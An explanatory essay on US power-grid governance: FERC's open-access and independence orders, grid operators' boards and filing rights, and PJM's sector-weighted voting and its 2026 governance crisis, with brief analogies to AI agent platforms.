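A code of conduct separated the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power. But both groups still worked for the same company, whose shareholders gained when its plants sold more power.

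In return, FERC let utilities seek compensation for some of their "stranded costs", such as the cost of plants built to serve wholesale customers that could now leave for cheaper suppliers. FERC considered this compensation as important to the transition as open access itself.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wanted FERC to go further. They suggested that utilities keep their lines but let a separate body operate them, which they thought would be easier to enforce than functional unbundling and cheaper than making utilities across the industry sell assets. Many utilities and state regulators replied that functional unbundling was enough. FERC had no evidence yet that it would fail, so it chose the less intrusive remedy and promised to reconsider if necessary.

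FERC encouraged utilities to set up independent system operators (ISOs) voluntarily and published eleven principles for judging their proposals, which Hogan and colleagues reprint. An ISO should be independent of every participant and every class of participants, and its employees should have no financial interest in any of them. FERC thought six months would be enough for employees who came from utilities to cut their ties and rearrange their pensions. The ISO should offer the whole grid under one tariff, without adding a charge when power crossed from one owner's lines to another's. It should control the lines, keep the grid reliable from day to day, relieve bottlenecks and publish information about the system. The remaining principles covered efficient management, pricing, coordination with neighbouring grids and a way to settle disputes without going to FERC.

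### What a line rating can be worth

Under Order 888, a rival had a right to use the utility's lines if they had spare capacity. But the utility still calculated the spare capacity, which takes some judgement because it depends on demand, equipment failures and what neighbouring systems are doing.

An invented example shows roughly how much that judgement can be worth. A city needs 100 megawatts (MW). It can import electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy one megawatt delivers in an hour. Inside the city, one plant can produce up to 60 MW at $30 per MWh, and another can make up any shortfall at $50. Customers pay a single price, set by the most expensive plant that has to run.

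The line carries only 60 MW, so it is congested, and the operator has to use a more expensive local plant for the city's other 40 MW. With a big enough line, the city would import everything at $20. Instead, the price is $30, and customers pay $3,000 an hour. The $30 plant earns just enough to cover its running costs.

Now suppose the operator is allied with the $30 plant's owner and declares that the line can safely carry only 30 MW. The $30 plant runs at its full 60 MW, but the city still needs 10 MW from the $50 plant, so the price for everyone is $50.

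| | Line declared at 60 MW | Line declared at 30 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 60 MW | 30 MW |
| $30 plant | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| $50 plant | 0 MW | 10 MW |
| Price per MWh | $30 | $50 |
| Customers pay, per hour | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of producing the power, per hour | $2,400 | $2,900 |
| The $30 plant earns above its running costs, per hour | $0 | $1,200 |

Customers pay $2,000 an hour more. Of this, $1,200 goes to the favoured plant, $500 is wasted because expensive plants replace cheap imports, and $300 goes to whoever collects the difference between the price in the city and the price at the other end of the line. If this happened for 500 hours a year, it would cost customers $1 million and earn the plant $600,000.

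The operator could do all this while charging every customer the published rate. It could explain its actions by citing hot weather, a repair or the need for a safety margin, and on some days that would be true. A port operator with its own trucks could similarly declare a crane out of service on a morning when its trucks already had their slots.

### Complaints and near misses

In the three years after Order 888, customers made complaints like these to FERC, alleging that utilities calculated and posted line capacity in their own favour, broke the rules that separated their employees, managed congestion unfairly and ran information websites that were hard to use. These complaints appear in FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), known as Order 2000.

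Many of these were allegations never tested in a formal case, and FERC accepted that most utilities had made good-faith efforts to comply. But it suspected that the complaints understated the problem. Customers told FERC they feared retribution from the company that carried their power. A formal case was also slow and expensive, and winning it could not bring back a sale a trader had lost months earlier. FERC added that even unfounded suspicion does harm, because companies hesitate to invest in a market they think is rigged. That harm is not evidence that utilities discriminated, but it is a decent reason to want an operator that nobody has grounds to suspect.

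FERC also admitted that it often could not tell afterwards whether a utility had favoured its own plants or simply applied a technical rule. Functional unbundling made favouritism harder, but utilities still had as much to gain from it, so FERC would have had to police every utility's internal communications indefinitely.

Safety was the other reason for change. More than 100 owners and 140 separate control areas each managed a piece of a grid that behaves physically like one machine. WPPI, a Wisconsin power supplier, told FERC that in 1997 trades within a neighbouring power pool overloaded a major line. Wisconsin's operators learned of the problem only when the line disconnected itself. Other lines then overloaded, and a large region came close to a blackout. In another case, owners cancelled every scheduled trade across a connection between two regions for maintenance, but 500 MW kept flowing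 through it. They could not work out whose power it was, so they could not ask anyone to stop it. This resembles the monitoring gap that Reid and colleagues describe for AI agents.

Such problems were becoming more common as trade grew. Operators had an emergency procedure for cutting trades to relieve overloaded lines. They used it more than 300 times in 1998 and more than 400 times in the first ten months of 1999.

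### Order 2000

In December 1999 FERC set out four characteristics it required of a regional transmission organisation (RTO), a grid operator that is much the same as an ISO. An RTO had to be independent of market participants, cover a large enough region, have operational authority over the lines in its care, and have exclusive authority over short-term reliability.

This authority is considerable. Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), the operator can order any power plant connected to its lines to change its output if the grid's reliability requires it. It can also refuse a line owner's request to take a line out of service for maintenance. The eight functions describe the operator's regular work:

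| Function | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Tariff | Run the transmission tariff and decide all requests for service |
| Congestion | Make sure that a market manages bottlenecks and sends efficient price signals |
| Parallel flows | Deal with power that spreads along routes other than the one in the contract |
| Ancillary services | Act as provider of last resort |
| Information | Run a single information site and calculate line capacity independently |
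| Market monitoring | Provide for objective monitoring of abuses and design flaws |
| Planning | Plan new lines and arrange for their construction |
| Coordination | Align reliability and market practices with neighbouring regions |

When an independent party has the duty to calculate line capacity, the utility in the city example can no longer declare 30 MW on a 60 MW line. But this helps only if whoever does the calculation has no stake in the $30 plant.

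### What independence meant in practice

The rule therefore sets fairly exact tests of independence. The operator, its employees and any directors who do not represent a market participant may not have a financial interest in any participant. No participant or class of participants may control the operator's decisions. The operator must be able to propose the rates and terms of transmission service to FERC on its own authority, although the line owners keep the right to seek to recover the cost of their lines. If participants have a role in the operator's decisions, auditors with no ties to the operator or its transmission-owning members must check its independence after two years, with further audits if participants own part of it.

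FERC also had to decide who counts as a market participant. The current definition covers anyone who sells or brokers electricity or provides ancillary services to the operator, unless the operator's decisions would not significantly affect them. FERC can add any other company with enough at stake. TAPS, a group of utilities that depended on other companies' lines, had argued for a broad definition because even an operator's routine decisions create winners and losers. The operator influences where new lines go, how congestion affects prices, and how much reserve capacity the grid buys. The port operator's choice of a rule for dividing the slots also created winners and losers.

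Some commenters thought FERC's independence requirements were too strict. The investment bank Salomon Smith Barney complained that the best-qualified directors might have to sell mutual funds and old investments. It also warned that strict independence would discourage companies from forming for-profit operators. Others replied that for-profit operators were a bad idea. PJM, by then an independent operator, argued that a company that makes money from owning lines will always prefer to build another line, even if it would be cheaper to run a different power plant.

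FERC let an RTO own lines, and at first let participants own part of an RTO. According to FindLaw's *Rules Spurring Formation of Regional Transmission Organizations*, FERC limited active ownership to 5% for one participant and 15% for a class of participants, unless it authorised more, and required participants to sell these stakes within five years, though they could keep passive ones. Several commenters objected that FERC would have to keep checking whether "passive" owners were passive.

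The main US grid operators became nonprofits that own neither power plants nor transmission lines. *How the RTO Stakeholder Process Affects Market Efficiency* (James, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that utilities kept their lines but handed over operational control. Grid users pay the operator's own costs (staff, control rooms and software) through charges under the tariff, so its income does not depend on which plants sell power or on voluntary contributions from members. New England's state regulators had urged FERC to make independent funding an explicit requirement.

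The arrangement also depends on published rules, because an operator without a financial stake can still be careless or give way to whoever complains most. The operator publishes its rules and charges in a tariff that FERC must approve, so participants can compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. Order 2000 contained much less about how a board should listen to participants, and FERC returned to that subject in 2008 with Order 719.

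### Did independent operation pay?

In 1996 FERC predicted that open access under Order 888 would save between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion a year. The forecast did not cover independent operators, but economists have since measured what happened when regions handed dispatch to an operator that ran a market.

In October 2004, a group of Midwestern utilities joined PJM. Before then, companies in the two areas traded through deals they negotiated one by one. Afterwards, PJM's auction decided which plants ran in both areas. The plants and lines were the same as the week before, so the switch to the auction is the most likely explanation for any sudden change in trade. In *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (2012), Erin Mansur and Matthew White found that trade between the areas grew sharply and price differences narrowed. They estimated the gain at roughly $160 million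 a year, several times the one-off cost of the switch.

Steve Cicala's *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (2022) covered the whole country. Areas adopted market dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012, so Cicala could compare those that had switched with those that had not, using hourly data on demand and on each generating unit's costs and output. Because fuel prices also changed over the period, Cicala used machine learning to predict which units would have run without the market. Market dispatch reduced production costs by about 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity with one another, which raised the gains from trade by 55%, and the cost of running expensive units while cheaper ones were available fell by 16%.

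This is good evidence that the whole package worked, but weaker evidence for independence in particular, because these areas got an independent operator, a common market and usually a larger region at about the same time. A biased operator running the same auction might have achieved part of the savings. But rival utilities probably would not have handed over their plants' schedules to an operator that one of them controlled, so independence may have been necessary for getting the rest. Lower production costs also do not guarantee lower bills, since producers may keep some of the savings.

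### Regions that stayed out

FERC never made membership compulsory. Under Order 2000, a utility that was not already in an approved ISO had until October 15, 2000 to propose joining an RTO or explain why it had not. FERC hoped voluntary talks would be quicker than a mandate and produce designs that suited each region. It said it would reconsider if they failed.

FERC already had some idea of where they might fail. By the end of 1999 it had approved, at least conditionally, five ISOs. Those in New England, New York and the PJM region grew out of existing power pools. California's came from a state mandate, as did the one in Texas, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction. Only the Midwest ISO had started with neither a pool nor a government order, and it was not yet operating.

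Elsewhere, talks dragged on or collapsed. The backers of IndeGO, a proposed operator for the Pacific Northwest and Rocky Mountains, gave up after more than two years. Some participants in such talks would have paid higher transmission rates under a common tariff, and some did not want to lose the prices in their old contracts. Owners disagreed about how to share revenue, and a few preferred to sell their lines to a for-profit company. None of these objections concerned the operator's neutrality. A company can trust an operator to be fair and still refuse to join because it does better under the present arrangement. This seems likely to matter for AI agents too, since a company that already runs a popular platform would have a lot to give up.

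In July 2001 FERC announced that the country should have no more than four RTOs, and in a 2003 white paper it said it would direct the remaining utilities to join an RTO. But it eventually gave up trying to create a uniform model, according to Welton (2022), a law professor who studies grid governance. About two-thirds of Americans live in regions with a grid operator, while utilities in the Southeast and much of the West have stayed vertically integrated. A producer in those areas that wants to reach a distant customer still relies mainly on the 1996 open access rules and on a utility that may also be its competitor.

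### Local wires

Even where an independent operator runs the transmission grid, a utility usually still runs the low-voltage distribution grid that connects homes and businesses. This mattered less when nearly all electricity came from large, distant plants. Now software can combine rooftop solar panels, home batteries and electric vehicles to provide the same services as a power plant, and most of these devices connect to the distribution grid.

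In *Virtual Energy*, the law professors Eisen, Mormann and Payne argue that this has recreated the original problem. In much of the country, the utility decides who may connect to the local grid and on what terms, and it also earns money from power that these smaller sources could replace. They propose that independent distribution system operators control the local grid instead. They expect these operators to protect open access, make local grid conditions more transparent, plan investment and improve reliability.

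This is essentially FERC's 1999 argument applied to local, lower-voltage lines. The argument is reasonable, but the savings measured by Mansur and White and by Cicala came largely from trade between areas and better use of large plants, so they are a poor guide to what a local operator would save. Eisen and colleagues expect utilities to resist, and suggest a "grand bargain" modelled on the compromise between employers and workers that produced workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. FERC struck its own bargain in 1996, when it opened the utilities' lines to their rivals and let the utilities seek payment for stranded costs.

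## Who sits on a grid operator's board, and who votes?

FERC wanted grid operators to be independent of the companies that use the grid, but operators also need those companies' knowledge. A gas plant's owner knows how fast the plant can start on a freezing morning, and a city utility knows how a new charge will affect its customers' bills. An operator will probably write bad rules if it ignores these companies, but it is no longer independent if it lets them write the rules. Each region has settled this conflict differently, and the choice can move hundreds of millions of dollars a year between sellers and buyers of power.

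### Independence and responsiveness

Orders 888 and 2000 dealt with independence, but by 2007 FERC was hearing that operators paid too little attention to their customers. It responded in 2008 with Order 719, which set four tests of responsiveness:

- Inclusiveness: any customer or other stakeholder that a decision affects can put its views to the board.
- Fairness: the operator considers everyone's interests equitably, and no single category of stakeholder dominates the discussion.
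- Minority positions: when stakeholders disagree, the board hears the losing side's case at the same time as the majority's.
- Ongoing responsiveness: the operator keeps taking input over time and tells stakeholders what it did with it.

According to Helbing's *Fifteen Years Later* (2023), the order changed little. All six operators under FERC's jurisdiction replied that their procedures already met the tests largely or entirely. Some offered small improvements. New York's operator, for example, would require its staff to include minority positions in the board's briefing papers. At a conference in February 2010, FERC considered comments from state consumer advocates, who argued that ordinary customers faced barriers to taking part. Later that year, it accepted all six replies on the same day and required no changes, but warned that it might return to the subject.

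Order 719 gives stakeholders a right to be heard, but no right to a vote or a board seat. FERC acknowledged a "natural tension" between independence and responsiveness, and it left each region to design its own board and voting rules.

### Who chooses the board

A board can consist of participants' representatives, people with no ties to participants, or a mixture. California's grid operator opened in 1998 with a board of 26 representatives from utilities, generators, customers and other groups. Such a board knows the industry well, but its members vote on rules that make or cost their employers money. The AAIF's board members would face a similar conflict if the foundation ever had to divide something scarce. In January 2001, during a power price crisis, California replaced the whole board with five people appointed by the governor.

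The new board was independent of the power companies but not of the governor. FERC ordered the operator to replace it, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC had no authority to give that order. FERC can refuse to approve an operator's rules, but it cannot dismiss the operator's board members. Welton regards the ruling as one reason FERC has so little control over how operators govern themselves.

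A board appointed by one governor is also hard for utilities in other states to accept, and many of them use a market that California's operator runs. In 2025 California passed AB 825, which allows an independent regional organisation to govern that market while the California operator continues to run the grid.

After the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas legislature replaced the grid operator's mixed board with one that has eight independent voting members and three nonvoting members: the chief executive, the head of the state utility commission and a representative of homes and small businesses. State officials set up the committee that selects the independent members.

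Board members at the other five operators have no ties to market participants. *Participatory democracy in dynamic contexts* (Lenhart and Fox, 2021) compared all seven operators, including the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers the plains states, and MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South.

| Operator | Who chooses the board | What members' votes do | Support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
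| California | The governor, with confirmation by the state senate | There are no members and no votes | – |
| Texas | A committee that state officials set up | Advise the board | Two-thirds |
| MISO | The members | Advise the board | Simple majority |
| SPP | The members | Advise the board | Two-thirds |
| New England | The existing directors | Oblige the board to send a proposal to FERC, though it may send its own as well | 60% on market rules |
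| New York | The existing directors | Members and board must agree | 58% |
| PJM | The members | Decide some subjects and advise the board on others | Two-thirds |

California's operator still consults widely. Its staff publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and revise it until it is ready for the board. MISO does hold votes, but its board can overrule them. SPP's votes are formally advisory, but a proposal that passes a lower committee goes to FERC without board review unless somebody appeals, so its members decide a good deal in practice.

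Financially independent directors can still face pressure. PJM's members elect its directors, and a director who hopes for another term has some reason not to annoy a large bloc of voters. The New England and New York operators avoid this by letting existing directors choose new ones, with advice from members and states. But a board that chooses its own members can lose touch, and outsiders can't easily remove a poor director.

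### How PJM counts votes

PJM, which has the most demanding voting rule of the seven, sorts its members into five sectors: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and "other suppliers". The end-use customers are mostly large factories and institutions, along with state consumer advocates. The other suppliers include hedge funds, traders and companies that pay customers to use less power at busy times.

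In each sector, PJM divides the number of yes votes by the number of yes and no votes, leaving out abstentions. It then adds the five shares. The highest possible total is 5, and a proposal passes if its total exceeds 3.335, or just over two-thirds. An invented vote shows how this works:

| Sector | Yes | No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use customers | 2 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Electric distributors | 6 | 14 | 0.30 |
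| Transmission owners | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Generation owners | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Other suppliers | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | 97 | 33 | 3.30 |

The proposal fails, although three-quarters of the voters supported it. If one distributor changed sides, that sector's share would rise to 0.35 and the proposal would pass with 3.35. It would also pass if three opposing distributors abstained. A vote counts for more in a small sector than in a large one. The total moves by 0.10 if one transmission owner changes sides, but by only 0.02 if one of the other suppliers does.

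The rule is meant to stop the largest group of companies from outvoting everyone else. Without it, the "other suppliers" sector would dominate, with about two-thirds of PJM's voting members. But the rule also lets any two united sectors block a proposal, because the remaining three can contribute at most 3.0, which is too little to pass it. In November 2025, end-use customers voted 9 to 1 against PJM's own proposal for connecting very large electricity users, with ten abstaining, and transmission owners voted 6 to 2 against it (PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025)). Those two sectors contributed 0.35 between them, so the proposal needed nearly every vote in the other three to pass, and it failed.

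Lowering the threshold to 3.0 would be a larger change than it sounds. The invented proposal above would pass comfortably. Two sectors could still block a proposal that the other three supported unanimously, but only if every voter in both sectors opposed it. Seth Blumsack, an energy economist at Penn State who has co-written many of the studies of PJM's votes, suggested this change and others to FERC in *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network*. FERC opened an inquiry into PJM's governance in 2026.

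New York and New England also weight votes by sector, and Blumsack finds no evidence of similar stalemates there. Their lower thresholds may be part of the reason. SPP's main committee uses a simpler formula that gives equal weight to two groups: members that own transmission lines and members that use other companies' lines. If one group supports a proposal strongly enough, the other cannot defeat it alone.

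### The right to propose a rule

Filing rights, the legal rights to propose rule changes to FERC, can matter more than seats on the board. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, FERC has to approve a proposal that is "just and reasonable", and many different rules can meet that test. If a city would pay $10 million a year under one way of sharing the cost of a new line and $15 million under another, both may be reasonable, and FERC judges the one that was filed rather than picking the better one. A 2017 court ruling that Welton describes also stops FERC from requiring more than minor changes as a condition of approval, so whoever files a proposal largely decides what it contains.

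A company without filing rights can complain under section 206. It has to show that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a different rule would be acceptable. FERC can also start such a case itself, but it rarely does.

PJM divides these rights three ways:

- The board can propose changes to the tariff, whatever the members think.
- The members control the Operating Agreement, which covers the election of directors and the voting process itself.
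- The transmission owners keep rights over some matters of their own, such as recovering the cost of local lines. Blumsack argues that this encourages them to build small local projects when a regional line would be more efficient.

As a result, PJM's board cannot fix the voting system without the consent of its voters. Moving a subject from one document to another is also difficult. In May 2024 members considered moving PJM's rules for planning new transmission lines from the Operating Agreement to the tariff, which would have let the board change them without a member vote. All 19 end-use customers that voted opposed the proposal, which failed (PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2024)). They were protecting a veto, although critics often describe customers as the weaker side at PJM.

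At other operators, the board and members share these rights. In New England, if 60% of members support a proposal, the board has to file it, but it can file a competing version alongside it and let FERC choose. This gives both sides a reason to be moderate, since FERC can accept the other side's version. In New York, the board and members have to agree before either can propose a change, which protects both but lets either hold up a change.

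States could also be given formal authority. MISO and SPP give committees of state regulators authority over how to divide the cost of new lines. PJM's states have an organisation that advises the board, but they have no vote and no filing rights. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, called it "absurd" that states in PJM, the largest region, lack rights that states in MISO and SPP have (Bacon's Rebellion's *PJM Technical Conference* (2025)). One reason to include states is that their regulators answer to elected governments and do not sell electricity. But the 13 states in PJM disagree about energy policy, so a committee of their regulators might also deadlock.

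### A vote that every option lost

In 2011 PJM's members voted on the demand curve for its capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. The curve sets how much capacity PJM will buy at each price, so a higher curve means more plants in reserve and larger bills. The members had six options, including no change, and rejected them all. Blumsack and Yoo, in *RTO Governance Structures Can Affect Capacity Market Outcomes*, give the yes share in each sector. These are the shares for the options with the highest and lowest expected prices:

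| Sector | Highest-price option | Lowest-price option |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Generation owners | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Other suppliers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Electric distributors | 0 | 1.00 |
| End-use customers | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | 2.30 | 3.11 |

The buyers' two sectors were unanimous and could block any increase. The lowest-price option came closest to passing and fell 0.22 short. In several recent PJM votes, eight to eleven transmission owners voted yes or no. With that turnout, two or three could have closed the gap by switching sides.

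The curve was a tariff matter, so the members' votes were only advisory. PJM's board filed the highest-price option, though three others had won more support.

Blumsack and Yoo estimated what each option would have cost by combining the curves with a model of the plants' offers for the 2015–16 auction. The price was $130.64 per megawatt per day under the highest-price option and $125.93 under the lowest. Blumsack and Yoo put the difference in total cost at $256 million for the year, but their daily totals imply roughly $300 million, or about 4% of what customers would have paid for capacity. The extra money would have bought another 360 MW.

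Blumsack and Yoo then counted the 2011 votes again under New York's rule, which weights the sectors slightly differently and requires 58% to pass. The lowest-price option would have won with 60.4%, and every other option would still have failed. They also simulated ranked voting, in which members put all six options in order of preference. The lowest-price option won every time under two ranking methods and more than 80% of the time under a third.

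The recount assumes that everyone would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is doubtful. If generators had known that 58% was enough, they would probably have worked harder on a compromise. The cheapest curve was also not necessarily the best, since extra capacity reduces the risk of blackouts. Still, the study establishes fairly well that the winner can depend on the counting rule, even when nobody's preferences change.

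### Who wins, and who doesn't vote

The 2011 vote fits a wider pattern. According to Blumsack, several studies of PJM's top committee, including earlier work with Yoo, found that members form two coalitions on the most contentious issues, with generation and transmission owners on the selling side and distributors and end-use customers on the buying side. The sellers have blocked changes that might have lowered the cost of capacity, and the buyers have blocked changes that might have raised it. Blumsack concludes that the research does not show either side consistently winning, but both are good at blocking changes, which produces a "culture of 'no'".

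A dispute in February 2019 followed this pattern. A company on the sellers' side proposed new rules for pricing reserves as a compromise, and a lower committee broadly supported them. The distributors and end-use customers then defeated them in the top committee. The rules would have passed with a threshold of 3.0.

Many members take no part at all. Teti and Blumsack (2024), in *By A Show of (Which) Hands*, studied votes at PJM, New York and New England, and tested whether members vote more when their vote is likely to matter. Blumsack's comments to FERC give the most striking figure from this work: about 60% of PJM's eligible members did not cast a single vote in the top committee in thirteen years. (The article's abstract gives the period of its data as 2010 to 2019.)

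Turnout can also be low in individual votes. In June 2025, 18 of 112 eligible generation owners attended a vote on how to divide the cost of plants that the federal government had ordered to stay open. Five voted yes, six voted no and six abstained (PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025)). The 11 companies that voted yes or no determined the whole sector's score of 0.455.

Members may be absent for reasons other than unhappiness. A company may join PJM only to trade in its market and have little interest in how PJM plans transmission lines. Following the process also takes expert staff, and many organisations employ people full-time to do it. For a small trader in a sector with several hundred members, that is probably not worth the expense. Still, a proposal that wins 70% of the vote may have the active support of only a small minority of members, so the result is weaker evidence of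 consensus than it appears.

### The case against member control

In a 2007 article that Helbing summarises, Michael Dworkin and Rachel Goldwasser argued that FERC relied too much on market forces to produce reasonable prices and gave too little weight to the public. An operator doesn't have shareholders who could lose money or voters who could remove it. If it makes an expensive mistake, its participants and their customers pay. Dworkin and Goldwasser wanted operators to consider the public interest as well as the interests of their formal stakeholders.

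Welton goes further and calls grid operators "private membership clubs" in which established companies write rules that favour themselves. In Welton's account, operators were slow to let batteries, rooftop solar and payments for reduced demand into their markets, and FERC had to force them with detailed orders. Welton's remedies include taking capacity markets away from operators, giving FERC and the states more control, and possibly replacing operators with a public agency.

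Walters and Kleit (2023), in *Grid Governance in the Energy-Trilemma Era*, trace the problem to corporatism, in which a fixed set of organised interests negotiates public policy. This worked tolerably when the main question was how to trade reliability against cost, because sellers and buyers could represent those two aims. When cutting carbon emissions became another aim, it brought in groups that had no seat. Environmental organisations can speak at PJM through a "user group", but they cannot vote. A household could in theory join, but it would have to pay a $2,000 application fee, a $1,500 review fee and $5,000 a year.

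Walters and Kleit also point out that members' subsidiaries and other affiliates have their own votes in PJM's lower committees. American Electric Power, a large utility, has one vote in the top committee but 19 in the committee on transmission planning. Transmission owners together have more than 100 votes there, which is nearly always a majority. Participants told Walters and Kleit that buyers rarely have more than 8% of the vote at this level. Buyers can block a proposal later, but they struggle to get their own proposals that far.

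It is hard to check how much this matters. According to PJM's *Oversight and Transparency Fact Sheet*, PJM publishes each member's vote in the top committee, but only sector totals for the committee just below it. Reports from lower committees are even patchier. In May 2025, members voted to suspend the rules so that PJM would not publish a detailed voting report for the top committee (PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025)).

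The critics' evidence has weaknesses too. One of Walters and Kleit's main examples is a 2019 rule that made many state-subsidised plants offer capacity as if they had no subsidy, which raised the cost of state support for renewable energy. They blame PJM's membership structure, in which no sector had a strong reason to object. But FERC imposed the rule, in a case that Calpine, a gas generator, brought, so a different voting system might not have prevented it.

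*PJM Governance*, Christina Simeone's report for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, found that established companies have an advantage, but did not find a clear bias towards them. Large companies can coordinate their affiliates' votes and afford to attend the meetings. In 2015, six members of the transmission sector had interests in power plants that could supply more than half of the capacity PJM needed at its summer peak. PJM counts these members as transmission owners, but they have plenty of reasons to vote like generators.

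Participants seem fairly content. James and colleagues found that a strong majority of the varied stakeholders they consulted thought the process helped markets work, partly by narrowing disagreements that would otherwise end up in court. Walters and Kleit accept this but argue that insiders' satisfaction is weak evidence of how outsiders fare.

The critics and the voting studies disagree less than they seem to. The studies compare sellers with buyers, both already members, and mostly cover the top committee, where votes are public. They cannot show which proposals failed earlier or what a non-member would have proposed. Stalemate also favors companies that built their business around an existing rule, because the rule stays when neither coalition can change it. A battery developer that needs a new rule before it can sell anything loses money every year that sellers and buyers block each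 other.

The proposed remedies differ, though. Blumsack wants the board to have filing rights over all of PJM's main functions, with members only advising it. This would speed up PJM's decisions but give more power to a board that the public does not elect. Walters and Kleit would open the process to everyone, with public records and formal comment periods like those of a government agency. That would help outsiders but probably make decisions even slower.

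### Clubs that members cannot replace

In *The promise and perils of exclusion*, the economist Lynne Kiesling (2026) offers a reason why these disputes persist, starting from James Buchanan's theory of clubs. When a swimming club adds members, each can pay less for the pool, but the pool gets more crowded. The best size is where the saving from one more member just offsets the extra crowding. Buchanan's clubs need little regulation because people who dislike the rules or the fees can leave and start another club.

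Like a club, a grid operator shares costs and sets conditions for using its market. Participants have to install approved meters, send data to the control room, follow instructions and prove that they can pay their debts. Kiesling thinks these conditions are necessary because one careless participant can overload lines that others depend on.

But unhappy participants cannot build a second grid, so a grid operator doesn't face the threat of a rival that keeps a swimming club's committee honest. Kiesling argues that good governance and outside oversight have to replace that threat. Voting rules, appeals, market monitors and FERC's supervision therefore have to discipline the operator in place of competition.

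The conditions that protect the grid can also keep out newcomers. A hypothetical $50,000 metering system is a trivial expense for a large gas plant but may be ruinous for a company that combines a few hundred home batteries. Established members may defend the requirement for good technical reasons, selfish ones, or both. Kiesling wants these conditions to adapt as technology changes, but each revision may need the agreement of members, the board, FERC and sometimes several states, any of which can delay it.

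Blumsack notes that transmission owners keep certain rights to withdraw from PJM, and that the threat of withdrawal can make important but controversial rules hard to adopt. Other participants lack a comparable way to leave. A generator that quit PJM in protest would still need the same lines to reach its customers.

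## What went wrong at PJM, the largest US grid operator?

In July 2026 FERC gave PJM's members until the end of September to agree on reforms to PJM's governance. This was a good test of whether a grid operator can reform itself, because the disputed rules included those that give the members their power. The members approved a plan by the deadline, but it kept their votes binding, gave them some new powers and did not satisfy the states.

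### A bigger job under the same rules

PJM's original job was to keep the grid reliable and give everyone access to the transmission lines. In comments to FERC, Blumsack traces how the job grew. A 2005 federal law gave grid operators new responsibilities for reliability. PJM's capacity market then made it responsible for resource adequacy, which means having enough power plants to meet peak demand. A later FERC order made decisions about where to build new lines more consequential. Meanwhile, states adopted policies for or against particular kinds of power plant, and PJM's market rules affected how well those policies worked.

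PJM's governance changed little over the same period. Deciding which plants run each hour is mostly a technical job, but designing a capacity market means deciding how much customers should pay for protection against blackouts, and engineers can't settle that on their own. A special team reviewed PJM's governance from 2009 to 2011 and discussed changing who holds filing rights, but the participants never agreed, according to *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026).

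Blumsack suggests that PJM could also leave the buying of capacity to the states, which would mostly use long-term contracts. PJM would still calculate how much reserve capacity the region needs and how much each plant contributes. The states might buy badly or disagree with one another, but voters would at least know who was responsible for the bill.

### Capacity prices since 2024

Capacity prices rose more than elevenfold in two years. The prices below come from the Congressional Research Service and an energy research institute, as cited by the advocacy newsletter Power Play NJ (2026) in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*. The last column shows what a utility that needs 1,000 MW would pay in a year at each price.

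| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day | Cost of 1,000 MW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $10.6 million |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $98.5 million |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $120.1 million |

New Jersey officials said many customers' rates would rise by about 20% from June 2025. PJM's board asked FERC in February 2025 to cap the price for 2026/27 and 2027/28, and a year later asked to extend the cap for another two years (PJM, 2026). The cap limits what customers pay but doesn't add power plants. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the July 2026 auction results compounded "alarm bells" (Howland, 2026).

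PJM expects demand to rise by 32 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, with 30 GW of that primarily for data centres, according to *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026). Consumers for Better Grid, a campaign group, puts the cost of data centres to consumers at $29.4 billion over the last four auctions (*Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM*, 2026).

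Supply has not kept up, because old plants have retired and developers have been slow to finish new ones. A PJM white paper, summarised in Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*, describes a "credibility trap" in which high prices signal that the region needs new plants but may not give investors enough certainty to finance them. Each auction sets the price for only one year, while a plant runs for decades. The price cap may make this worse, because investors now know that the authorities will step in when prices get high.

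### How much of this was the fault of governance?

The members' veto is less to blame for high bills than critics often suggest. PJM's board can ask FERC to change the capacity market rules without the members' consent, and it has often done so. In December 2022, for example, the board acted alone to stop customers in one area from paying more than four times what they should have for a year's capacity. In February 2026, it proposed a faster way to connect new power plants after members had failed to agree on any of twelve packages.

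Still, directors who act alone may later lose their seats. In 2025 members voted out two incumbents, including the board's chair, and then refused to reconsider one of the votes, according to RTO Insider. Members can reject a director for many reasons, but the remaining directors would surely have noticed, and each must win re-election after three years to stay on the board.

Growth in demand is probably the main cause of the price increases. PJM's governance seems to have slowed its response, especially in transmission planning and the energy market, where the board needs the members' consent.

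### FERC's deadline

FERC held a conference on PJM's governance on July 23, 2026. Swett said that PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis", and told its members that FERC would use its full legal authority unless they had credible reforms, or at least an agreement in principle, by the end of September. The other commissioners complained that PJM's process was too complicated and too secretive. One, David LaCerte, wanted to send every member a ballot so that the public could see where each company stood. Peter Lake, a White House official, said the administration would "not tolerate continued failure".

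Swett preferred not to carry out the threat and hoped members would reach reforms "without commission intervention" (FERC, 2026).

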